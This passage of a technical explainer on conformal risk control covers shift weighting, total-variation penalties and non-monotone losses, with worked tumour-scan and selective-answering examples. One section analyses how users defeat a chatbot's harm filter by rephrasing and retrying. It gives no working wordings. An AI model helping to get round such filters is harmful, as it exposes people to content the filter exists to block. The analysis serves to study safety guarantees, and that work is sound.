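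(number of calibration cases with a loss above ℓ + 1) / (n+1) ≤ 1−β.

With 999 scans, at most 49 may have a loss above 0.2.

A limit on the average loss protects much less against large misses. If the average loss is at most 10%, nearly half of the scans could still have a loss above 20%. However, the quantile limit doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds ℓ, so a scan that misses 21% of the tumour counts the same as one that misses all of it. CVaR, the average loss over the worst cases, reflects the size of those losses.

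The probability again averages over calibration sets. Snell and colleagues had earlier developed a method that bounds the quantile for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

### Groups and single inputs

A limit on average loss can hold even when one group's loss is much higher than another's. Angelopoulos and Bates report that prediction sets built with the standard classifier score tend to contain the true class too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones. An alternative score adds up the class probabilities, from most to least probable, until it reaches the true class. It usually narrows the gap in coverage between groups, but doesn't guarantee a limit for any group.

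A guarantee for each group requires calibration within each group, as Rahman and colleagues did with the arguments of tool calls. Groups can overlap, as when a child is scanned on the new scanner. For a monotone loss, such a patient can get the more cautious of the two groups' thresholds. This cannot raise the loss, so the limit still holds for children and for patients on the new scanner. It may not hold for children on the new scanner unless they are calibrated as a separate group. Angelopoulos handles overlapping groups with a more general method, which he applied to predictions of reoffending across race and sex.

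The patient's question about one scan has no such answer. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the standard guarantee does not apply to the set for a specific input, and that sets valid for every input are not available in practice. The calibration set contains no copy of the patient's scan, so without an assumption about how the losses of similar scans are related, the calibration data cannot rule out a large loss on this one. The hospital can tell the patient only that the program misses at most 10% of the tumour on average over scans like those used for calibration.

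### A known change in the inputs

Suppose the hospital calibrates on 1,000 scans, 800 from an old scanner and 200 from a new one. In later use, 80% of the scans come from the new scanner. The calibration cases and the next case are no longer exchangeable. If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for it by weighting each calibration case by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of input x in use) / (probability of input x in calibration).

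This is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the old scanner and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the new one. For a new input x, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ that satisfies

(w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

At some threshold, the program might miss 4% of the tumour on an average old scan and 13% on an average new one. With a 10% target, the unweighted rule would accept this threshold because it gives (32 + 26 + 1)/1,001, or 5.9%. For a scan from the new scanner, the weighted rule gives (8 + 104 + 4)/1,004, or 11.6%, and so rejects it. The actual risk in use would be 11.2%, which is also above the target.

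When the inputs shift, the proof changes only in the step that conditions on the bag. Case i in the bag is now the new one with probability proportional to w(Xᵢ), rather than 1/(n+1), so the expected loss given the bag is the weighted average that the rule limits.

The new case's weight also multiplies the reserve B. In this example, an input 200 times as common in use as in calibration would add 200 to both sums, so the left-hand side would be at least 17% (200/1,200) even if every calibration loss were zero. The rule would then return the safe endpoint. Although the threshold depends on x, the guarantee is still an average over all inputs in use.

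The guarantee has three requirements that go beyond the original theorem:

- The inputs may change, but the relation between inputs and true answers must stay the same. If the hospital starts to treat a new kind of tumour that looks like healthy tissue, weighting by scanner does not help.
- Every kind of input that occurs in use must have been possible in calibration. A third scanner, absent from the calibration data, has no finite ratio.
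- The user must know the ratios, at least up to a common factor, which cancels.

In practice, users estimate the ratios. One way is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs in current use, which needs no labels. If the classifier assigns probability p to "current use", the ratio is proportional to p/(1−p). Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on simulated data with one input variable, which was more spread out in use than in calibration. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 0.1, the unweighted rule exceeded the target, while the weighted rule met it with indistinguishable results for estimated and true ratios. This was an easy case because the true ratio was a simple function of a single number. For images or text, the classifier has to estimate a ratio over thousands of dimensions, and the theorem does not cover its errors.

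### An unknown change

Even if nobody knows how the data distribution has changed, the risk can still be bounded in terms of the size of the change. The usual measure of that size is the total variation (TV) distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration cases and Zₙ₊₁ the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the limit, for the ordinary unweighted rule, as

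E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + B · (TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)).

The preprint and the ICLR version both print the sum without dividing it by n. The inequality holds for independent cases but is almost always useless. If each of 1,000 calibration cases is at a distance of 0.01 from the new one, the sum is 10, and a loss between 0 and 1 is always below 10.1. The sum is so large because the proof replaces all n calibration cases with draws from the new distribution and adds up the n changes.

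Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, swap the new case with one calibration case at a time, which produces an average instead of a sum. For independent cases with equal weights and losses between 0 and B, their result gives

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + 2B · (TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)) / (n+1).

In the same example, with a target of 0.1 and B = 1, this is 0.12. The factor of 2 is there because a swap changes two cases.

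When all the calibration cases come from one distribution P and the new case comes independently from another distribution Q, the factor disappears. The calibration set determines λ̂, and at any fixed threshold, moving from P to Q raises the expected loss by at most B · TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + B · TV(P, Q),

which is 0.11 in the example.

Every version of the penalty is proportional to B. A distance of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the limit when B is 1. In the MRI example, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100, the same distance adds 1, which is ten times a target of 0.1.

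An increase close to this bound can actually occur. Suppose that one new case in a hundred is of a kind that never occurred in calibration, and the system always incurs the maximum loss on it. The distance is then 0.01, and the risk rises by nearly 0.01 × B. No number of calibration losses would reveal the problem.

Lowering the target to offset the penalty works only if the distance is smaller than α/B. For α = 0.1 and B = 100, the distance must be below 0.001. Showing with 95% confidence that even one known kind of new case is rarer than that requires about 3,000 recent cases in which it never occurs. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the penalty is typically unknown.

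### Giving recent cases more weight

When data drift slowly, recent calibration cases are probably closer to the new one than old ones are. Farinhas and colleagues therefore let the user fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and choose the smallest λ for which

(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

The distances in the penalty are multiplied by the same weights, so cases far from the new one count for less. Unlike the likelihood ratios, these weights do not have to be correct for the inequality to hold, but poor weights leave a large penalty.

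Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one case to the next. With 1,000 equally weighted, independent cases and B = 1, the penalty can reach 10 percentage points. If the weight shrinks by 1% with each step into the past, the penalty is at most about 2 points. But the weights then sum to at most 99, so the rule always reserves at least B/100 for the new case, however much data the user collects.

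Farinhas and colleagues tested these weights on simulated sequences of 2,000 cases with up to ten labels each. They set a target of 20% for the share of labels missed and ran each setting ten times. In one setting the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly at two points, and in another it changed gradually. The table shows the average loss.

| Data | Equal weights | Weights that shrink by 1% per step |
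|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two abrupt changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

The weighted rule met the target on average in both settings where the ordinary rule missed it, and was slightly more conservative when nothing had changed. Farinhas and colleagues also tested both rules on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. During a noisy period, the ordinary rule set the threshold too low, while the weighted rule stayed near the target.

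These results are encouraging for slow drift, but the theorem bounds the expected loss only by α plus an unknown penalty. An average over time can also hide a period of high loss. Just after an abrupt change, nearly all the weight is still on cases from before the change, and the rule can't adjust until it has new labelled cases.

### Users who adapt and models that change

People who use a filtered chatbot can see which requests it refuses and rephrase them, so the data can shift in response to the threshold, unlike drift in electricity data. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and the filter lets half of them through. If each harmful request that gets through has a loss of 1, the risk is 1%. If attackers find wordings that always get through, the risk doubles even with the same number of harmful requests. If more people learn those wordings and harmful requests rise to 20% of the traffic,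 the risk reaches 20%.

Retrying has a similar effect even when the filter's error rate per attempt stays the same. If each harmful attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A calibration set of single requests contains no such repeated attempts.

The weighted rule cannot repair this, because the developer does not know the ratio. An estimate from last week's traffic describes how users reacted to last week's threshold. A new threshold changes their behaviour again, so the ratio that the rule takes as input depends on the threshold it outputs. Some successful wordings will also never have occurred in calibration, and for these there is no finite ratio. The total variation limit still holds, but a determined attacker has an incentive to make the distance large, and can bring the penalty close to its maximum by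 concentrating on the inputs with the highest losses.

Updates to the model cause a different problem. If the hospital replaces its tumour program, it can run the new one on the stored calibration scans, whose labels are still correct, and choose a new threshold. The guarantee then holds again, provided that the developers did not train the new program on those scans or select it for its performance on them. A company that updates its chatbot needs reviews of the new answers, because its existing harm scores apply to the old model's answers. The exception is a shift caused by the system's own policy, where the developer may be able to compute the ratio.

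Angelopoulos and colleagues list the need to know the form of the shift as one of their method's two main limitations, and add that most statistical methods share it. Recalibrating on fresh, labelled cases works once a change is over, such as after a scanner has been replaced. But when users keep adapting, the threshold always reflects their behaviour at the last calibration. If reviewers need two weeks to label a sample, attackers have at least two weeks to use a new wording before the threshold can be updated.

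## Why the method fails when more caution can raise the loss

If the loss can rise with the threshold, only step 3 of the proof fails. The chosen threshold λ̂ is still at least as cautious as λ′, the imaginary threshold that takes the new case's loss into account, and the expected loss at λ′ is still at most α. But the loss may be higher at λ̂ than at λ′, so the expected loss at λ̂ may exceed α.

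How much the guarantee weakens depends on how far the loss can rise. If raising the threshold never adds more than ε to the loss on any single case, step 3 adds at most ε to the bound, and the risk is at most α + ε. A loss that never rises by more than 0.01 is nearly as good as a monotone one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without such a limit, the risk can be arbitrarily close to the loss bound B for any target above B/(n+1).

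### Selection among noisy estimates

The proof uses the coin-flip losses described earlier. At each of N thresholds, the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently for every threshold and case. At the endpoint, the loss is always 0.

Take p = 0.5, α = 0.3 and n = 20. The rule accepts a threshold if the sum of the calibration losses plus 1, divided by 21, is at most 0.3, so at most five of the 20 losses may be 1. Every threshold below the endpoint has a risk of 50%, so ideally none would pass. But 20 fair coin flips produce five heads or fewer with probability 0.0207, and the rule stops below the endpoint if any of the N thresholds is this lucky. The new case's expected loss there is still 0.5, so the risk is

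0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.0207)ᴺ).

| Thresholds below the endpoint | Chance that at least one passes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 18.9% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 87.6% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.50 |

The risk first exceeds the target of 0.3 at 44 thresholds. (The formula printed in the paper lets six losses pass instead of five, which would raise the chance for one threshold to 0.0577. The slip does not affect the conclusion.)

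The average calibration loss at a threshold fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of the risk at that threshold. With 20 cases and a true risk of 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so it is rarely as low as 25%. However, only one of the N estimates has to be low enough for the rule to select a threshold. Similarly, someone who flips 1,000 fair coins 20 times each will almost certainly find at least one with five heads or fewer, but that coin will still have a 50% chance of heads on each later flip.

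With a monotone loss, if the average calibration loss is low at one threshold, it is at least as low at every more cautious one. The rule therefore cannot pick an isolated threshold where the loss is low by chance, however many thresholds it searches.

More calibration data also helps. With 100 cases instead of 20, a threshold passes if it has at most 29 losses, which happens with probability about 0.000016. The risk with 1,000 thresholds is then 0.8%, and it exceeds the target only with about 57,000 thresholds or more. Aldirawi and colleagues show that in this example the number of calibration cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. By their bound, 93 cases are enough for a thousand thresholds, and 180 are enough for a million.

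The proof brings the risk close to B, which is 1 here, by raising p. As N grows, some threshold is almost certain to pass, so the risk approaches p, which can be set arbitrarily close to 1. This requires an unrealistically large number of thresholds. With p = 0.95 and 20 calibration cases, a given threshold passes with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the risk gets near 0.95 only with roughly 10¹⁶ independent thresholds. In a real system, neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same output and their losses move together, so there are far fewer independent chances for a threshold to pass by luck.

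The example therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error in practice. Aldirawi and colleagues ran the ordinary rule on their object-detection loss, which penalises missed objects and extra detections. With 200 thresholds and 2,500 calibration photographs, the mean test loss was close to the 33% target, although the theorem does not cover this loss.

### A failure with three cases

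The rule can fail even when the list of thresholds is short and none of them is too risky on its own, though the coin-flip example might suggest otherwise. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example that has three cases and four thresholds. The numbers here use a target of 0.4 and a loss bound of 0.6.

| | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
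| Loss on case A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on case B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on case C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The three cases arrive in random order. The first two form the calibration set and the last is the new case. The rule requires the two calibration losses to sum to at most 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6.

| New case | Calibration sums at λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ | Chosen threshold | Loss on the new case |
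|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | λ₁ | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | λ₂ | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | λ₃ | 0.6 |

The new case always has the largest possible loss, so the risk is 0.6, one and a half times the target. Fixing any one of the four thresholds in advance would have kept the risk to at most 0.4, and the average loss falls from left to right. The rule fails because the threshold it chooses depends on which case is missing from the calibration set, and the missing case has its highest loss exactly where the rule stops based on the other two.

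This mechanism works only when the data are dependent. The calibration pair determines which case comes next, just as the first two of three cards determine the last. If the cases were independent draws from A, B and C, the pair would carry no information about the new case, and the risk could not exceed 0.4. Although the three cases are dependent, they are exchangeable, so they meet the theorem's condition on the data.

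### Monotonising the loss

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a simple repair. For each case, replace the loss at λ by the largest loss at λ or any more cautious threshold:

L̃(λ) = the largest value of L(t) over all t ≥ λ.

Then apply the usual rule to L̃ and call the resulting threshold λ̃. The proof that this restores the guarantee takes two lines:

1. Raising λ removes values from the comparison and adds none, so L̃ is monotone. It also never exceeds B and equals L at the endpoint, so the theorem applies and E[L̃(λ̃)] ≤ α.
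2. L is never larger than L̃, so E[L(λ̃)] ≤ E[L̃(λ̃)] ≤ α.

The user computes L̃ as a running maximum from the endpoint towards less cautious thresholds. Only thresholds that the system can use matter, so a rise in the loss between two points of a fixed grid can be ignored. In the three-case example, the repaired rule picks λ₃ whichever case is new. The loss at λ₃ is 0.6 for C and 0 for A and B, so the risk is 0.2.

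The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases, but the repair can make the method far more cautious than necessary. The tumour program described earlier removes specks by keeping only the largest patch of marked pixels. On four of nine calibration scans, a patch of healthy tissue might briefly become the largest and replace the tumour, until the two patches merge at the next threshold. With a target of 0.3 and a loss bound of 1, the nine losses may sum to at most 2.

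| | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of five ordinary scans | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on each of two scans with a rise at 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on each of two scans with a rise at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum of the nine losses | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Sum of the nine monotonised losses | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

The original losses first meet the limit at λ = 0.4, whereas the monotonised ones don't meet it until 0.8. The two scans whose loss rises at 0.8 have a monotonised loss of 0.9 at every lower threshold, even at 0.4, where the program misses only a tenth of the tumour. The extra caution has no benefit here, because the average loss across all the scans is 0.2 at the repaired threshold and 0.1 at λ = 0.4, and the higher threshold also allows more healthy tissue into the mask.

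Monotonising works worst when the loss penalises caution. One example is the filter whose designer assigns a loss of 0.2 to refusing a harmless request. The most cautious setting refuses everything, so the monotonised loss on a harmless request is 0.2 at every threshold. A filter that refuses no harmless requests then has the same monotonised loss on them as one that refuses them all. If the target is below 0.2, even the most cautious setting exceeds it on harmless requests, and the guarantee does not apply.

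Monotonising the loss fails completely for the error rate among answered questions. The loss is α for a withheld answer, and the system withholds every answer at the endpoint, so the monotonised loss is at least α on every case and at every threshold. Adding the worst-case loss for the new case pushes the average above α, so the rule always returns the endpoint. The guarantee holds, but only because the system never answers anything.

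Monotonising the loss can make predictions much more conservative on real data too. Aldirawi and colleagues found that monotonising the object-detection loss raised the mean number of detections per photograph from 5.1 to 12.6. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the repair only for nearly monotone losses.

### Monotonising the average loss

A milder fix applies the same operation to the average calibration loss instead of the loss on each case. In effect, the rule then picks the smallest λ at which its inequality holds there and at every more cautious threshold.

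In the tumour example, this rule picks λ = 0.4, because the sums at 0.4 and above are all at most 1.8. The late rises occur at different thresholds on different scans, so no single sum includes them all. The largest average can never exceed the average of the largest values. Prinster and colleagues use this inequality to explain why monotonising each loss was far more conservative in their tests on medical answers. If the losses of many cases rise at the same threshold, the average rises too, and the milder repair also chooses a more cautious threshold. In a simulation by Aldirawi and colleagues, most losses had a bump near λ = 0.42, and both repairs chose more cautious thresholds because of it.

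Changing the search direction also fixes the problem with coin flips. The rule can leave the endpoint only by first accepting the threshold just below it, which happens with probability 0.0207 no matter how many thresholds lie beyond that one. The risk is therefore about 1% for every N. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for the number of thresholds for the same reason.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the risk at or below α in the limit as the number of independent calibration cases grows. They wrote that it was unknown whether the same holds for a finite calibration set. Prinster and colleagues have since shown that it does not always hold for exchangeable data, and they built their three-case example for this rule. In each row of the second table, the sums at the chosen threshold and every more cautious one are within the limit, so the milder repair picks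 the same thresholds as the ordinary rule and has the same risk of 0.6.

The guarantee also fails for independent cases, which the limit theorem assumes but the paper's example does not cover. A system with two settings shows this. At the endpoint, it withholds every answer, at a loss of 0.099 each. At the other setting, it answers every question and is wrong 11% of the time, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. The target expected loss is 0.1, and there are 1,000 independent calibration questions.

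Withholding always satisfies the inequality, since (99 + 1)/1,001 is just below 0.1. Answering satisfies it if at most 99 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, which happens in about 14% of calibration sets. The risk is therefore

0.099 + 0.14 × (0.11 − 0.099) ≈ 0.1005,

which is above the target. The loss is not monotone because withholding a right answer raises it from 0 to 0.099. With only two settings, the ordinary rule makes the same choices and has the same risk.

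The excess is only about 0.05 percentage points, and for this system it disappears as the calibration set grows. A user might well tolerate an excess that small. But guaranteeing a bound of exactly α for the monotonised average requires either a further assumption about the losses or a stricter limit on the calibration average.

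## Guarantees for losses that are not monotone

When the loss can rise with the threshold, the risk can exceed the target because the choice of threshold depends partly on luck. Three papers from 2026 limit the damage. Each proves an inequality of the form

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + excess,

and a user who knows the excess can subtract it from the target in advance. Angelopoulos measures it by how much a single case can change the average loss. Aldirawi and colleagues compute it from the number of thresholds and calibration cases. Prinster and colleagues measure it by how far the threshold moves when one calibration case replaces another.

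### How much one case can change

The original proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the threshold that the user would pick if the new case's loss were known. Angelopoulos keeps the comparison but measures the difference between the two. Take n+1 cases, hold out each one in turn, choose a threshold from the other n, and record the loss on the held-out case. A rule is β-stable if

E[average held-out loss] ≤ E[average loss of the n+1 cases at λ′] + β.

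If the cases are exchangeable and the rule ignores their order, the risk is then at most α + β. This holds because each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the left-hand side is the risk of the rule, and the average loss at λ′ is at most α by the definition of λ′.

For a monotone loss, no held-out loss under conformal risk control exceeds the same case's loss at λ′, so β is 0 and the guarantee reduces to the original theorem. In the example with three cases and four thresholds, every held-out loss is 0.6 and the three losses at λ′ average 0.4, so β is 0.2 and the limit of 0.6 equals the risk.

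The theorem holds widely because it is close to a restatement of its own definition. It does not require a bound on the loss, and the rule can choose several numbers at once instead of one threshold. The only difficult part is showing that β is small, which requires assumptions about the losses.

### Bounds for particular kinds of loss

For non-monotone losses, Angelopoulos studies the plain rule, which picks the smallest λ whose average calibration loss is at most α and reserves nothing for the new case. His first bound covers any loss between 0 and 1 on a grid of m+1 thresholds, provided that the cases are independent and the loss at the endpoint is 0. Fix a margin t. By Hoeffding's inequality, a threshold whose risk is above α + t has a calibration average of α or less with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Adding up these probabilities over the grid gives

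E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + t + (m+1)·exp(−2nt²).

The user can pick the t that minimizes the right-hand side. With 1,000 calibration cases and 101 thresholds, the best t is about 0.072 and the excess is 7.5 percentage points. This argument bounds the risk directly, without using β.

Smooth losses do much better. Suppose that no loss curve changes by more than K per unit of λ, and that the average loss of the n+1 cases crosses α with a slope of at least s. Before the crossing, the average must also stay clearly above α. Removing one case moves the average by at most 1/(n+1) at any threshold, so the crossing moves by at most 1/(s(n+1)), and the held-out loss changes by at most K times that distance. The excess is therefore at most

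K / (s(n+1)).

With K = 2, s = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this is 0.4 points. The condition on the earlier part of the curve matters because, if the average loss comes close to α at two distant thresholds, removing a single case can move the chosen threshold from one to the other. Losses that change in steps, such as those that count pixels or labels, do not strictly meet the smoothness condition.

The third bound is for a classifier that answers only when it is confident. The user wants at most a share α of the answers it gives to be wrong. Rank the n+1 questions by confidence, and let J be the largest number of places that the cutoff moves when one question is removed. Only the questions that the cutoff passes over change their loss, each by at most the larger of α and 1−α, so

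β = 2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[J] / (n+1).

If E[J] is 3, α is 0.1 and n is 1,000, β is 0.0054.

The printed corollary says that accuracy among the given answers falls short of 1−α by at most β, but it leaves out a division. A limit of α + β on the expected loss means that

P(wrong and answered) ≤ α · P(answered) + β,

so the error rate among the answers is at most α + β/P(answered). If the system answers half of the questions, the possible excess in this example is 1.1 points instead of 0.5.

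Angelopoulos expects J to be small when the model ranks its answers well. He also bounds E[J] by the expected number of places in the ranking where the running error rate lies in a narrow band just above α. The proof appears to be wrong, because it counts the places where removing a case changes whether the limit is met, but the cutoff can jump over many places in between.

The problem arises when a model ranks its answers badly. Suppose the most confident tenth of its answers are all wrong and the rest are all right, with a 10% limit and 1,000 questions. The running error rate starts at 100% and can reach 10% only at the end of the list, so the rule answers everything if at most 100 answers are wrong and answers nothing otherwise. Exactly 100 are wrong in about 4% of samples, and removing one right answer then moves the cutoff by about 1,000 places. E[J] is therefore about 42, but at most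 11 places can lie in the band. The formula for β in terms of J is still valid and gives 7.6 points.

### Estimating β from the calibration set

Users rarely know the slope of the average loss or the value of E[J], so Angelopoulos estimates β with a bootstrap. He draws n+1 cases at random from the calibration set, with repeats allowed, and does this many times. For each draw, he computes the average held-out loss minus the average loss of the full draw. The estimate is the mean of these differences, or 0 if the mean is negative. He then runs the rule with the target lowered by this estimate.

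No theorem shows that the estimate is large enough, and he leaves the proof as an open problem. The estimate can be too small if the calibration set contains no case of some rare and damaging kind, because none of the draws will contain one either. Strictly, β should also be the value for the rule at the lowered target, which may differ from the value at the original target.

The estimates of β in his experiments were small. For a ResNet-152 classifier on ImageNet, required to be 90% accurate on the images it answered, β was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images. Over 100 random splits, accuracy was typically just below 90% without the correction and just above 90% with it. In the polyp experiment, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that are healthy, β was about 0.00007 with 500 calibration images, and the results with and without the correction overlapped almost entirely. Learn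 then Test, the high-probability alternative, was more conservative in both experiments.

These are favourable cases, since the average loss of a good model usually crosses the target once and clearly. They show that β can be tiny even when the loss is not monotone, but a user with a different loss has to measure β again.

The theory also covers rules that minimise an average loss instead of keeping it below a limit. Angelopoulos chose the polyp threshold that minimised one minus intersection-over-union and estimated β at 0.000056. Here, stability guarantees only that the loss on a new image will be close to the lowest average the rule could reach on the full data.

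His last experiment corrected predictions of reoffending for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The original prediction was the COMPAS risk score divided by 10. He then fitted one correction for each of five groups, three by race and two by sex, using least squares. This makes the remaining errors average zero in every group of the calibration set, even though the groups overlap. Because the fit is stable, the averages are also approximately zero for new people. With 1,000 of the 6,787 records used for calibration, the correction removed nearly all of the bias in each group.

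The theorem behind this result assumes that no group's indicator is a linear combination of the others. In the experiment as described, everyone has exactly one of three races and one of two sexes, so the race indicators sum to one and so do the sex indicators, which violates the assumption. Dropping one of the five indicators would fix this without losing any group.

### A limit for any bounded loss on a grid

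Aldirawi and colleagues need no estimate of stability. They keep the ordinary conformal risk control rule and let the loss depend on the threshold in any way at all. Their theorem has four conditions: the thresholds form a finite grid of m values, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, every loss lies between 0 and B, and the risk at the endpoint is at most α. The risk of the chosen threshold is then at most α + D(m, n), where

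D(m, n) = B·√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2·√(2n·ln(2m))).

The proof uses the largest gap between the average calibration loss and the true risk at any threshold on the grid. If a threshold passes the rule, its average calibration loss is at most α, so its risk is at most α plus that gap. If none passes, the rule returns the endpoint, whose risk is at most α by assumption. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at each threshold, and combining the m bounds shows that the largest gap is at most D(m, n) on average.

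The table gives D in percentage points for a loss between 0 and 1.

| Calibration cases | 100 thresholds | 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

A finer grid increases D only slightly, because D grows with the square root of the logarithm of m. Halving D takes four times as many cases. For 1,000 cases and about 100 thresholds, D is smaller than the 7.5 points from Angelopoulos's grid bound, although both rely on Hoeffding's inequality.

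This theorem requires only the average loss at the endpoint to be at most α, whereas the original theorem requires the loss there to be at most α on every case. But it assumes independence instead of exchangeability, so it does not cover the example with three dependent cases.

To keep the risk at or below α itself, the user runs the rule with a target of α − D. The endpoint must then have a risk of at most α − D, because the rule may still have to return it.

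### Whether the excess is real

Aldirawi and colleagues construct losses for which the rule exceeds its target by a constant times √(log m / n), the same rate as in D, so the excess is not just a weakness of the proof. The losses are again coin flips, but the other thresholds are now only slightly worse than the endpoint.

A numerical version uses 10,000 calibration cases, 100 thresholds and a target of 10%. The endpoint has a risk of 10%, and each of the other 99 thresholds has a risk of 10.6%. A threshold passes if at most 999 of its 10,000 losses are 1, which happens about 2.4% of the time when the risk is 10.6%. The 99 thresholds pass or fail independently, so at least one passes in about 91% of calibration sets, and the overall risk is about 10.55%. The excess of 0.55 points is roughly a third of the 1.8 points that D allows.

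This proves that the rate is sharp for the conformal risk control rule, but Aldirawi and colleagues note that it does not prove minimax optimality, which would mean that no other rule can have a smaller worst-case excess. In this example, a rule that always returned the endpoint would have no excess.

Extra knowledge about the loss can reduce D. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of λ, neighbouring thresholds have similar risks, so adding more of them gives luck few new chances. The proof checks an imaginary grid of N thresholds and pays for the gaps between them:

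excess ≤ the smallest value over N of D(N, n) + K·(length of the threshold range)/(N−1).

This limit does not depend on how many thresholds the user searches. With 10,000 cases and thresholds between 0 and 1, it is about 2.2 points for K = 1. The ordinary D is smaller until the grid has roughly 2,400 thresholds, so the refinement helps only with very fine grids.

Low variance helps more. If the standard deviation of the loss is at most σ at every threshold, the excess is at most

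σ·√(2·ln(2m) / n) + B·ln(2m) / (3n).

With 5,000 cases, 200 thresholds, B = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.5 points, compared with 2.7 for D. The user has to know σ in advance. Estimating σ from the calibration losses gives a bound that holds with high probability, which does not by itself limit the expected loss.

Aldirawi and colleagues also allow the data distribution to change by a known likelihood ratio. The rule then weights each loss, and D grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. In the example with two scanners, where that weight is 4, keeping D the same size requires sixteen times as many scans.

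### Tests of the grid correction

The first test used simulated data with ten possible labels per case, 10,000 calibration cases and 100 thresholds. The loss is 0.10 plus a penalty of at most 0.25 for wrong labels in the output and another penalty that rises and falls as the number of labels grows. The target was 0.15. An empty output has a loss of 0.10 and serves as the endpoint, so the corrected rule meets every condition of its theorem. The table gives averages over 400 repetitions.

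| Rule | Mean test loss | Repetitions above 0.15 | Labels in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.147 | 10.5% | 1.26 |
| Target lowered by a bootstrap correction | 0.144 | 3.2% | 1.14 |
| Each loss monotonised | 0.142 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Average loss monotonised | 0.147 | 10.5% | 1.26 |
| Target lowered by D | 0.128 | 0% | 0.64 |

In this simulation, a more cautious threshold means fewer labels, and the safest output is empty. The correction therefore reduces the output, to an average of 0.64 labels, although Aldirawi and colleagues present their rule's small outputs as a sign that better control need not enlarge the output. Monotonising each loss also had no repetitions above the target, and it kept more labels.

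The second test used their object-detection loss, with 2,500 calibration photographs, 800 test photographs, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33. Across 3,000 random splits, the average test loss exceeded the target about 48% of the time under conformal risk control and 45% under their bootstrap correction, which uses the 90th percentile of the absolute differences where Angelopoulos uses the mean. Monotonising each loss reduced the share to 2%, with an average of 12.6 detections per photograph. Lowering the target by D reduced it to 1%, with an average of 8.7 detections. The uncorrected rule averaged 5.1.

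The uncorrected rule's mean test loss was close to 0.33, and a rule that meets its target on average exceeds it in about half of all splits, so the 48% is not a failure. The experiment therefore shows how conservative each rule is on this loss, but it includes no case where non-monotonicity noticeably raised the expected loss.

The corrected rule also lacked its formal guarantee here. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the stronger endpoint condition, and it appears from their results to have been false. D(200, 2,500) is 0.0375, so the lowered target was 0.2925, while the average loss at the endpoint was about 0.32. The corrected rule's mean test loss of about 0.31 lies between these two values, so the rule probably often found no passing threshold and fell back on the endpoint.

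### Searching from the safe end

Prinster and colleagues study the rule that monotonises the average loss, which amounts to searching from the endpoint and stopping before the first violation. The rule's risk can exceed α, and they examine by how much.

Their theorem assumes that the cases are exchangeable, that the loss is at most α at the endpoint, and that no loss curve changes by more than K per unit of λ. It also uses replace-one stability. Given the bag of n+1 cases, compare the threshold chosen without the new case with the threshold chosen without some other, fixed case. If the two differ by at most ε on average, then

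E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + K·ε.

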